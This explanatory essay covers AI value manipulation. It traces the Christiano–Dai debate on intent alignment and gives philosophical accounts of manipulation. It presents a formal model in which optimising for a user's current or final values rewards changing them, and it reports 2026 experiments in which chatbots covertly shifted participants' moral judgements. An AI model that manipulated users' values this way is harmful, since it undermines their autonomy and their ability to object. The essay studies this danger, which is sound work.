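# Protecting Human Values from Manipulation by Capable AI Systems

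## What is the problem, and why was it separated from AI alignment?

Value manipulation means changing what a person cares about by bypassing their reasoning. Cults and demagogues have long done this. It became a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because a system that argues better than its users and talks with a great many of them might change people's values more skillfully and on a larger scale than any human persuader. A related worry is that a system could do the same damage while trying to help.

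Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI adviser to help with her will. She has always believed that people owe most to those near them, so she plans to leave her savings to the local hospital. The adviser asks why nearness should matter, and she has no good answer. Over weeks of conversation, she comes to think that nearness does not matter, then that distance in time is no different from distance in space, and finally that people alive today matter very little compared with the enormous number who may live later. She leaves everything to a fund for the far future. The adviser did what she asked at every step, supplying the arguments she requested and drafting the will she dictated.

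Her approval does not settle whether this went well, because she is judging by standards she picked up in the conversations. She would have been appalled when she first sat down to write the will, but that does not settle it either, because people sometimes find out that they were wrong. The arguments may have been good, or they may have been bad ones that a well-meaning adviser happened to make irresistible. Or the people who run the fund may have paid for the adviser. The adviser could have been obedient in all of these cases.

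In this debate, a person's values are what they care about for its own sake, including the moral standards by which they judge acts and outcomes. The teacher's values include her sense of whom she has obligations to, but not her savings. Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes, values or behaviour by communication, and most of it is harmless. It becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, instead of giving reasons that survive scrutiny. Most manipulation is meant to produce a purchase, a vote or a belief about some fact. Value manipulation changes the target's values, which makes it harder for them to object afterwards. Someone manipulated into buying a bad car can find out and be angry, but someone whose moral standards have shifted may no longer hold the standard by which they would have objected.

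### The narrow meaning of "alignment"

Most technical work on the safety of advanced AI is called alignment. Whether the teacher's case counts as alignment depends on what the word means. In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

The definition concerns motive, and Christiano's model was a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it but not know that H would mind. The assistant may even try to build an aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake. None of these mistakes makes the assistant less aligned, and learning more about H would make the assistant better but not more aligned. In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes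 apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned because A was trying to get H what H wanted.

By this test, the teacher's adviser passes if it was honestly trying to help her, even if its arguments were bad. Christiano deliberately left the problem of working out which thing is right out of the definition, but he did not mean that an aligned system could be careless about it. By "wants" he meant some idealised version of a person's wishes, which he admitted he could not yet define, and he expected an aligned system to try to clarify those wishes. It would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice mattered to H against how annoying the question would be. If it still got this wrong, the fault would lie in its judgement.

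AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated Christiano's proposal in a comment that many readers found clearer than the original. Researchers had usually split the job of building a safe system into defining the behaviour they wanted and then optimising for that definition. Shah read Christiano as splitting it instead into motivation, which means getting the system to try to do what people want, and competence, which means making it capable enough to succeed.

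Shah liked this division for several reasons. If the definition is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may exploit the error and cause a disaster. A system that is trying to help but is somewhat incompetent will probably make smaller mistakes, and seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Humans also show that the motivation half is possible, since it is easy to imagine a person who sincerely tries to help, but hard to imagine one who could work out the optimal behaviour for someone else's goals. Shah granted that the new division was informal and had little research behind it, while the older one could draw on the mathematics of expected utility. But he thought the new one put the major, urgent difficulty in one place, under motivation. Skill at philosophy and skill at resisting manipulation both fell under competence.

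### What Dai thought had gone missing

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, agreed that it was useful to separate motivation from competence, but he saw no reason to think that this also separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. Two problems he considered crucial were now in the half that sounded less urgent: helping people better understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

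The disagreement was partly about the word "alignment." Dai pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had used it for the whole project of making advanced AI turn out well. A reader told that alignment was the most urgent problem could take the word in that broad sense or in Christiano's narrower one. Christiano agreed that people shouldn't use a definition to lower a research topic's priority, and he regretted having written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He kept the narrow sense because he wanted to discuss the problems separately and compare them. He later called it "intent alignment," which made the terms clearer but did not resolve the dispute over priorities.

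Another of Christiano's reasons for keeping the subjects apart was that he thought the danger was real but not fundamentally about AI. He argued that values change anyway because of new technology, economic and military competition, and the death of each generation. AI might make the dangerous changes happen sooner without also speeding up the understanding needed to handle them. Dai replied that AI researchers should work on a problem if AI makes it much worse or if some feature of AI design might fix it, and he thought this one qualified.

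They also disagreed about how to describe it. Dai used the term value corruption, which is wider than value manipulation because it covers any change of values for the worse, intended or not. Christiano avoided the phrase because people tend to take it as a demand that values stay fixed, and because it suggests a sharper distinction than anyone can draw. He preferred to say that a society's values evolve and that people have preferences about how. Dai thought this wording took a side in an old philosophical dispute. Mathematicians want true beliefs, not just beliefs that change in ways they prefer. If there are truths about ethics as well, a person could get exactly the moral development they asked for and still end up wrong. Christiano doubted that the difference would change what anyone had to build. He said that his preferences about his own future values could be complicated, that he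 could be mistaken about them, and that they could include a preference for reaching the truth.

### Two routes to harm

Dai described the dangers more fully later in 2018. The first involves no intent to harm. He began with two well-known weaknesses of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on the kind of photograph it learned from can fail on an unfamiliar kind, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which look ordinary to a person but which the classifier confidently gets wrong. Human moral judgement also developed in a narrow range of situations, and Dai saw no reason to expect it to be free of the same faults.

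An AI aligned in Christiano's sense could trigger them. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development fails to keep up. It could offer them something that appeals irresistibly to one part of their motivation, like a video game or social media feed but far stronger. It could answer a sincere request for moral arguments with ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive, as the teacher's adviser may have done. Even an innocent search for what someone would like best carries this risk, since the option she rates highest may be the one that best exploits a flaw in her judgement.

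Dai used a thought experiment to show how unreliable our instincts may be in unfamiliar situations. A person playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. People have no experience from which to form an intuition about whether the player may switch the game off. Leaving it running is not automatically the safe choice, because that might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

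Shah thought the comparison with classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but argued that both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want. He gave cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where even human persuaders got past both. On balance, Shah agreed that wrong but very persuasive arguments probably exist. He added that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in, while classifiers fail on inputs close to their training data. That is a fair reason to trust people in strange situations that arise by chance, but it is less reassuring about situations that a capable system has picked because human reasoning fails there.

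The other route is deliberate. In Dai's example, Alice stands to gain if Bob's values change, so she tells the AI aligned with her to change them, and it does. By Christiano's definition the AI is still aligned, because it was trying to do what its operator wanted. An unaligned AI could attack Bob too, but solving alignment would not remove the threat from Alice.

Bob may have an aligned AI of his own, but Dai expected it to be at a disadvantage because its success is harder to measure. Alice's AI can check whether Bob has accepted the new values or started doing things that benefit her, and it can learn from the results. Bob's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how anyone would score that. Bob could cut off all outside contact, even with friends, who might be repeating what some AI has told them, but he would then lose most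 of what helps a person grow morally.

Dai saw a second imbalance, between people who are sure of their values and people who are not. A man convinced that only the glory of his god matters can have his AI block every message that might change his mind, and by his own standards he loses nothing. Someone who suspects she still has things to learn about ethics cannot do that without risking the loss of messages she could learn from. Dai based these arguments on the structure of the tasks, without experiments, and they do not establish how large the attacker's advantage would be.

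Few people worked on the subject under Dai's name for it. About seven years later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* tag page was still a stub, and Dai had written the first four posts it listed. But a forum tag is a crude measure of interest, and researchers who study persuasion and manipulation mostly publish elsewhere.

### Shah's three claims

Shah answered the original objection in two sentences. They contain three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

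Shah argued that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help us understand our values and take no irreversible, high-impact action in the meantime. Dai accepted that the system would see this, but thought that actually helping would be much harder. He also asked how it could recognise a high-impact action before anyone knew which values to measure the impact by. For example, to someone who holds that preventing suffering is all that matters, failing to fight the technological progress that leads to space settlement might itself be an irreversible disaster.

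Most employees know which decisions they can make themselves and which to bring to their manager, and Shah thought an AI could learn the same. Dai, however, saw the manager as the weak point, because merely asking her a question might corrupt her judgement. Shah proposed gradually widening the range of things the AI does, so that people have time to work out what they want. He thought the deepest part of the work was metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He was optimistic that a helpful AI would assist operators who want this kind of help, but very pessimistic that it would help with metaphilosophy if they did not see the need for it.

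Defending values takes great competence, and there is no time to acquire it gradually. Shah himself was pessimistic about this. A cautious AI can wait while its teacher works out what she wants, but Alice's AI has no reason to wait for Bob. Shah did not say whether he meant Bob's own ability to resist or the ability of an AI that protects him, and one might be much easier to build than the other.

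Dai has since become more pessimistic about the time needed. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he suggested that defence against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades, judging by the progress of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Both claims are conjectures. The estimate matters only if a defence requires a general account of good reasoning, and some partial protection might be possible without one.

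Shah had said that the danger was less urgent because it was further away. When Dai asked why it was further away, Shah withdrew that reason, saying he had an intuition that the problem was not urgent and had expressed it badly. He suggested instead that developers have to make aligned systems as capable as unaligned ones anyway, or economic pressure will favour the unaligned ones. People would then have defenders about as strong as their attackers, though he acknowledged that this is not enough if defence is much harder than attack. The argument also doesn't help Alice, whose AI is already aligned. For cases like hers, Shah looked more to making people more cautious and to coordination among them than to technical research. He also suspected that he had been talking about getting AIs to do what people want while Dai was talking about making the future go well, so his remark about motivation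 being the urgent part had never covered Dai's problems.

Christiano also put motivation first, because his rough guess was that work on it was about ten times as cost-effective, though he said he would gladly see others work on how values change. Neither he nor Shah claimed to have shown that the problem could wait. The claim about competence is also in tension with the claim about distance. A danger twenty years away is urgent today if the defence takes thirty years to build. Dai thought people should start work even if the problem was distant, if only to learn how hard it is, because a very hard problem would be a reason to slow down the development of advanced AI.

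## When is a change of values manipulation, and when is it learning?

People change their values all the time, and often they are right to. A man who never thought about animals gets a dog and stops eating meat. A woman brought up to despise a neighbouring people makes friends among them and is ashamed of what she used to think. A defence that kept everyone's values as they are would block these changes along with the bad ones. In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on philosophy and AI safety, argues that AI systems should not cause changes of value illegitimately or hinder legitimate ones.

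A defender therefore needs some way to tell learning from manipulation. The retired teacher who left her savings to the far future may have learned something, or her adviser may have manipulated her. The defender could look at how her values changed, whether she approves of the change, or whether her new values are better than her old ones.

### How the change came about

Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, lists ways Irving might get his friend Tonya to do X when she is inclined to do Y. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He could heighten a fear she has about Y. He could nag her, or let her know that he will sulk if she does Y. Few of these tactics give Tonya much information about whether X is a good idea.

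Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is essentially hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy rather than their finances. Secrecy clearly matters in many cases. If the teacher found out that the fund had paid for her adviser, she would look at the adviser's arguments again. But Irving's sulking works only if Tonya knows about it, so either sulking is not manipulation or manipulation does not require secrecy.

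Noggle's own account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. As the philosopher Michael Klenk summarises it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, Irving wants Tonya to be more afraid of Y than he thinks she should be. This account covers open tactics as well as hidden ones, but whether an act counts as manipulation depends on what the person or system doing it believes. An adviser that mistakes its own bad arguments for good ones isn't tricking anybody, so by this account the teacher's well-meaning adviser did not manipulate her, however badly she ended up. That may be the right way to use the word, but it leaves out half of Dai's worry, since he also feared systems that corrupt people's values while trying to help.

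*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation in a way that can be measured. It starts from the usual contrast between offering reasons that survive a person's scrutiny and deliberately bypassing their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It then distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate, even if the attempt fails, because trying disrespects the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A developer can therefore count manipulative tactics in a model's output before release, and separately test in experiments with people whether their beliefs or behaviour changed.

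Outcome harm is a hard criterion to apply to changes of values. Whether the new will goes against the teacher's interests depends on what she cares about, which is what changed. By her old values the hospital's loss is a real loss, while by her new ones she nearly wasted her savings on the hospital. Process harm is appealing as a criterion largely because it avoids this problem. An observer can recognise gaslighting without deciding whether the victim's new values are better.

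But an influence can pass the process test and still be dangerous, because a person's scrutiny is limited by their ability to spot flaws. The teacher scrutinised what her adviser told her and had no answer to it. If some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive, as Dai and Shah both thought likely, they will survive the scrutiny of most people who hear them. We could instead require that an argument survive ideal scrutiny, but then somebody has to know what ideal moral reasoning looks like. An adviser could also slant a conversation using only sound arguments, by leaving out the best ones on the other side.

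The test also fails in the other direction, because many good changes of value involve little reasoning. New parents do not usually argue themselves into loving their child. Ammann gives two examples about jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts, and he comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members. Neither was argued into loving jazz, and they end up with the same value, but most people would say that something went wrong in Elsa's case.

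For Ammann, the difference is how far Daniel and Elsa each directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She calls this legitimacy, by analogy with political philosophy, where the word refers to the procedures of institutions. In her third, less clear example, a recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley jazz videos until Finley is obsessed with jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley was not looking for anything either, and the company had designed the algorithm largely to make money. Ammann places this case between Daniel's and Elsa's, and she says that self-determination alone cannot settle every case. She wants to test the idea on parenting and education, which are hard cases because adults shape the values of children who never asked them to.

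One reader objected that some good changes cannot safely be stopped halfway, just as it would be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. The reader asked why an exit is necessary if a person endorses the change now and would still endorse it knowing more. Ammann took the objection seriously and granted that her criterion would sometimes forbid good things, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse.

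The teacher looks fairly safe by Ammann's criterion, since she could have closed her laptop on any evening. But the freedom to stop protects only someone who still wants to stop, and by the fourth week, the earlier conversations had made her want to continue. Whether she was steering the process depends partly on whether that wish was really hers.

### Whose approval counts

People face a milder form of this problem without any AI. The essay *Choosing for changing selves I* starts with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. They should consider how likely rain is and how much they mind getting wet. Deciding whether to have a child is harder, because the child will probably change what they value. They must also decide whether to go by their current values or the values they will have when they live with the result.

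When an AI system is involved, its actions help determine which values the person ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. The standard model of an AI's decisions consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. The paper replaces the single reward function with several, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and lets the AI's actions change that state of mind. A plan's total score then depends on which state of mind's reward function is used to calculate it.

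In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist while the AI shows him the theories and returns to his natural state when it stops. Natural Bob scores a step +10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories, while converted Bob scores the same actions −100 and +100. Each Bob scores every step this way, including steps when he would be in the other state of mind.

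Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI shows him conspiracies for three steps. By his initial values, each step is worth −100, or −300 in total. By his final values, each is worth +100, or +300 in total. Scoring each step by the values he holds when it begins gives −100 for the first, because he is not yet converted, and +100 for each of the other two, for a total of +100. If the AI instead does nothing for three steps, Bob stays natural, and he scores that at +30 throughout.

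| Values used for scoring | Do nothing, 2 steps | Show conspiracies, 2 steps | Do nothing, 3 steps | Show conspiracies, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

No plan that mixes the two actions beats the better of these plans. Leaving Bob alone always scores higher by initial values, and converting him always scores higher by final values. By current values, *n* steps of conspiracies score −100 + 100(*n* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*n*, so leaving him alone is better over two steps and converting him is better over three or more.

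This does not depend much on the exact figures. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple settings in which the person can change once and cannot change back. If the long-run average score available after the change is higher than any available without it, scoring by current values will favor the change once the plan is long enough. Nobody has to give the system the goal of changing the person, because the change is part of the plan with the highest total score.

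Judging a change by whether the person approves afterward is the most dangerous of these rules, because a successful manipulator has shaped the values used to judge it. When Bob's final values set the score, converting him scores 100 and not converting him scores 10, even in a plan of one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after reading it.

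Requiring Bob's approval before the AI changes his values protects him if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist. But if he already is one when he meets the AI, the same rule would lead the AI to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." Asking Bob again every few months might not free him, because he would still want to stay as he is.

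Scoring an AI's actions by a person's initial values can even lead it to push the person away from those values. Carroll and colleagues adapted a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but would hate the life if he had it. If the AI is scored by Derek's initial values, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable. If it is scored by his current values at each step, it should leave him alone. If it is scored by his final values, it should push him until the last step and then stop.

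Perhaps every version of the person should have to approve, a rule Carroll and colleagues also analyzed. Under this rule, a plan is acceptable only if each version of the person that the AI could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the acceptable plans, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because natural Bob scores any exposure to conspiracies lower than doing nothing.

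Diana's case is a problem for the unanimity rule. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired she does not want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more in future. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana exactly the same scores as Bob, so any rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two alike, and under the unanimity rule the trainer should not nudge her. Many people would want to protect Bob from the conspiracies but would at least hesitate to protect Diana from the nudges. Any justification for treating them differently has to come from something other than the scores, such as how the change happens or the merits of the state of mind it leads to.

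Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules. One scores plans by the values the person would have held if the AI had done nothing. This prevents lock-in, but it forgoes any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway and still lets the AI push Derek into poetry. They concluded that each rule either leads to influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

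Adding up the scores of natural Bob and converted Bob assumes that they share a scale, and nobody has shown that they do. A sceptic might object that the scores were chosen to produce the result. If natural Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score it far below −100, and a longer plan would not change the result. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to reverse the outcome, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end.

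Another possible judge is Bob as he would be if he knew everything relevant and reasoned well. Philosophers have long liked this idea because it explains how people can be mistaken about what they value. Roderick Firth, a philosopher who developed a version of it in 1952, thought the ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the idea can guide a real system. Nobody can put Bob into that condition and ask him, so a developer would have to guess what the ideal Bob would say, and could guess wrong.

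Ammann raises a different doubt, that a person may have several ideal versions who disagree with one another. The teacher could hear every relevant argument, starting either with the needs of the people around her or with the number of people who may live later. She might end up with different values depending on where she started, though she would be fully informed either way. Choosing between these versions of her would require an independent standard of good moral reasoning, which the appeal to an ideal judge was supposed to provide.

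Bob's case is easier than the teacher's in one way, because becoming a conspiracy theorist mostly changes his beliefs about facts. Carroll and colleagues let a "reward function" reflect moods and beliefs as well as values, because the methods that infer what people want from their feedback cannot reliably separate them. They mention that a designer could score every plan as the person would judge it with correct beliefs. If the conspiracy theories are false, this would restore natural Bob's judgments. But the teacher may already have every fact about the hospital and the fund right, so the same remedy would work for her only if values can be correct too.

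### Can values be correct?

As Dai saw it, Christiano's talk of evolving values leaves no correct values to miss, and this mattered for two practical reasons.

An AI's obligations depend on whether there are correct values. If people merely have preferences about how their values change, the AI can follow those preferences. If there are correct values, the AI and its designers may have a duty to help people find them, which could require solving open philosophical problems.

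The other was how bad failure would be. Suppose a civilisation's values drift in a direction its members would once have rejected, and it then reshapes the universe to suit the new ones. On the preference view, something of worth survives, because the universe still reflects values its inhabitants hold. If there are correct values, the same civilisation could be perfectly content and have lost almost everything of worth. Dai thought nobody can yet be certain which view is right, so researchers should not describe the problem in words that make it look easier and less serious than it may be.

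Christiano thought that most people do not care about preventing drift in their own values, yet he put the expected loss from drift fairly low. Dai asked whether he meant that drift does no harm when people do not mind how their values drift. Taken strictly, that would have the odd implication that a manipulator could make manipulation harmless by first persuading the victim not to mind.

Christiano's view need not go that far, since he allowed that people may want their values to move towards the truth. He and Dai would probably want an AI to do much the same things for people who want this. Dai would still say that people who don't want it could be making a terrible mistake, but on Christiano's wording it is harder to say what the mistake would be.

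People have views about how their values change, and the preference view also needs to take these into account. Bob's scores leave them out because he can rate what the AI does but cannot directly rate a change from one state of mind to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. The teacher might be willing to end up with any values that good arguments lead her to, but unwilling to reach the same values through flattery. If the AI respected that wish, the process test would rest on her own values rather than on an outside rule. This is an attractive way to develop Christiano's position, but a wish about how to change is itself one of her values, and a patient manipulator could start by changing that wish.

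A commenter on Dai's 2018 post questioned whether it makes sense to call values mistaken. When an image classifier labels a cat as a toaster, people can look at the picture and see the error. A person's values have no such outside check, unless there is an objective morality. The commenter argued that a value system cannot be wrong by its own standards, because those standards determine what counts as wrong.

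Dai answered that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it. It would be a mistake to treat those random responses as the person's real values and rebuild the world around them. He admitted he did not know how to state this formally.

The commenter objected that basic values are all arbitrary in a sense, because if a further reason justified them they would not be basic. He also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random. If someone then talked him into a ranking, that person would more likely have changed his beliefs than his values.

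Dai replied that some values still seem less arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that a person learned as a child, or values with deep philosophical justifications, seemed to him less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. Values produced by random extrapolation seemed to him closer to the cosmic ray case.

He partly conceded the point about indifference. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, not directly to physical reality, so in a sufficiently alien situation they have no model to judge by. But whatever builds the models can also be fooled. He thought many ineffective charities might succeed by fooling the part of the brain that estimates how much our actions help others.

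Dai's answer does not depend on an objective morality. A donor who wants to help the sick and gives to a charity that helps nobody has failed by her own standard. But that is a mistake about facts, which the commenter readily accepted. It is harder to say what has gone wrong with a donor who knows how little the charity does and has come to value giving for its own sake. Dai hoped that philosophy could find the right way to extend people's values from the parts that make sense to the parts that do not. That research programme gives the donor no test she can use now.

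Another commenter argued to him that either people can never recognise when their values misfire, so the problem has no solution, or they can, so they are already immune. This ignores timing, because people who are capable of recognising a mistake may still need someone to slow them down until they do. A gambler may see clearly at sixty, after losing his house, what he could not see at thirty.

If Dai is right about the small region, some of the teacher's steps deserve more suspicion than others. She can try out the idea that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's by working with strangers, and by talking to people who have lived by that principle for decades and seeing how it has affected them. Neither she nor anyone else has comparable experience to draw on when weighing everyone now alive against the enormous number of people who may live later. Her conclusion may still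 be true, but she would have the most trouble noticing a bad argument here, so she has the most reason to wait before signing the will and to ask how she came to find the idea so convincing.

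## Do conversations with AI change people's values?

The retired teacher is invented, so her story cannot show whether conversations with an AI change what people care about. Most experiments on AI persuasion cannot show this either, because they measure political opinions or factual beliefs, and a voter can turn against a tax without changing what they care about. Two experiments from April 2026 measured moral judgement instead. In both, people discussed moral cases with a chatbot that researchers had told to argue in a particular direction, then judged the same cases again about two weeks later.

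### Rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much overall well-being they produce.

Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots, and the person discussed each dilemma with the chatbot before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the same dilemmas alone. Of the 160 people who signed up, 124 remained in the analysis. They had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, an average of two or three per person for each dilemma, so the arguments they heard for either philosophy were generally short.

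Counting the answers people give to these dilemmas doesn't show why they gave them. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a dilemma in which you are driving when a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Someone who says you should swerve may care a great deal about saving more people, or may have few qualms about hitting someone.

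Conway and Gawronski (2013) dealt with this in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* by using process dissociation, a technique from memory research. They paired each dilemma with a second version. In the second version of the car accident, a group of children stands where the old lady was, so swerving would break the rule against harming people and also do more damage. This version is congruent because both moral outlooks reject the harm, while the original is incongruent because they disagree.

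The method treats each answer as the product of two tendencies. *U* is the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer. *D* is the probability that aversion to causing harm decides it when concern for outcomes does not. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, either tendency is enough to make the person reject the harm:

P(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

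In an incongruent dilemma, concern for outcomes favours the harm, so the person rejects it only if aversion to harm decides the answer:

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

*U* = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject | incongruent) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose Maria rejects the harm in six of ten congruent dilemmas and four of ten incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and her *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports similar averages in a real sample, 0.19 for *U* (standard deviation 0.28) and 0.47 for *D* (standard deviation 0.27). The table shows how Maria's scores might change after she talks to each chatbot.

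| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After the utilitarian chatbot | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After the deontological chatbot | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

With the utilitarian chatbot, Maria changes only two answers out of twenty, but her *U* doubles and her *D* stays the same. One person's score is therefore a crude measure, though averages over a group are steadier. The formula for *D* also divides by zero when *U* is 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant from the first study.

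### How far people moved

Lyu and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. Psychologists usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. Before the conversations, the groups scored almost the same. Immediately afterwards, the group that had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on the deontological measure (*d* = 0.90), and the group that had talked to the utilitarian one scored higher on the utilitarian measure (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later the gaps were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73.

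These figures can be roughly converted back into answers. If the participants varied about as much as the people in the stress study, a rise in *U* from 0.2 to 0.4 would be about 0.7 standard deviations. The utilitarian gap that remained after two weeks might then be about two answers in twenty, which suggests a change too small to call a new moral philosophy.

After the conversations, the average deontological score fell from 0.60 to 0.37 in standardised units, and the average utilitarian score fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Only the deontological fall was statistically significant, and Lyu and colleagues describe that effect as fading slightly and the utilitarian one as stable. The two falls are too similar, though, to support a theory about which kind of moral change lasts longer.

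The first study had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Both of its groups took the same tests on the same schedule, though, so the gap between them is still good evidence that the chatbots had an effect. A second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian one. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations and barely changed deontological scores. This study measured only the immediate effect.

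The study's participants also said how they would vote on 11 new policies that the chatbots had not brought up. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot changed these answers by changing participants' moral scores. Through its effect on deontological scores, the deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant such effect on any of them.

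Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to do wrong will be wary of endorsing any change. But the 11 policies included abortion freedom, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, and few moral outlooks oppose all of those. A simpler explanation is that the deontological answer to all 20 dilemmas is no, so people who had just practised saying no may have kept doing so. The estimate is also weaker evidence than the shift in scores, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but how much their scores then changed was not random.

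The two-week result in the first study has a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues take it as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and were not just going along with the chatbot. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so someone who remembered deciding that the driver should swerve could give that answer again without having adopted any principle. Using new dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested this better.

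### Five minutes about a manager and his relative

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked people about more everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, most of them in their early twenties, rated eight such cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. Four of the conversations were about the case, and the other four were about harmless subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, forty-seven of them rated all eight cases again.

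In conversations about the case, the chatbot had instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, without revealing this. To make someone more lenient, it might ask what pressure the manager was under or whether the harm could be undone. To make someone stricter, it might bring up the duties of his position or the people he had passed over.

Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and reached 4.7 after two weeks. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over time, but neither of the later changes was statistically significant. They also report very large effect sizes, the highest of which is 2.269 in the results section but 2.069 in the abstract. The changes in scale points are easier to interpret. After two weeks, lenient people had become about a point and a half stricter,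 and strict people about two-thirds of a point more lenient.

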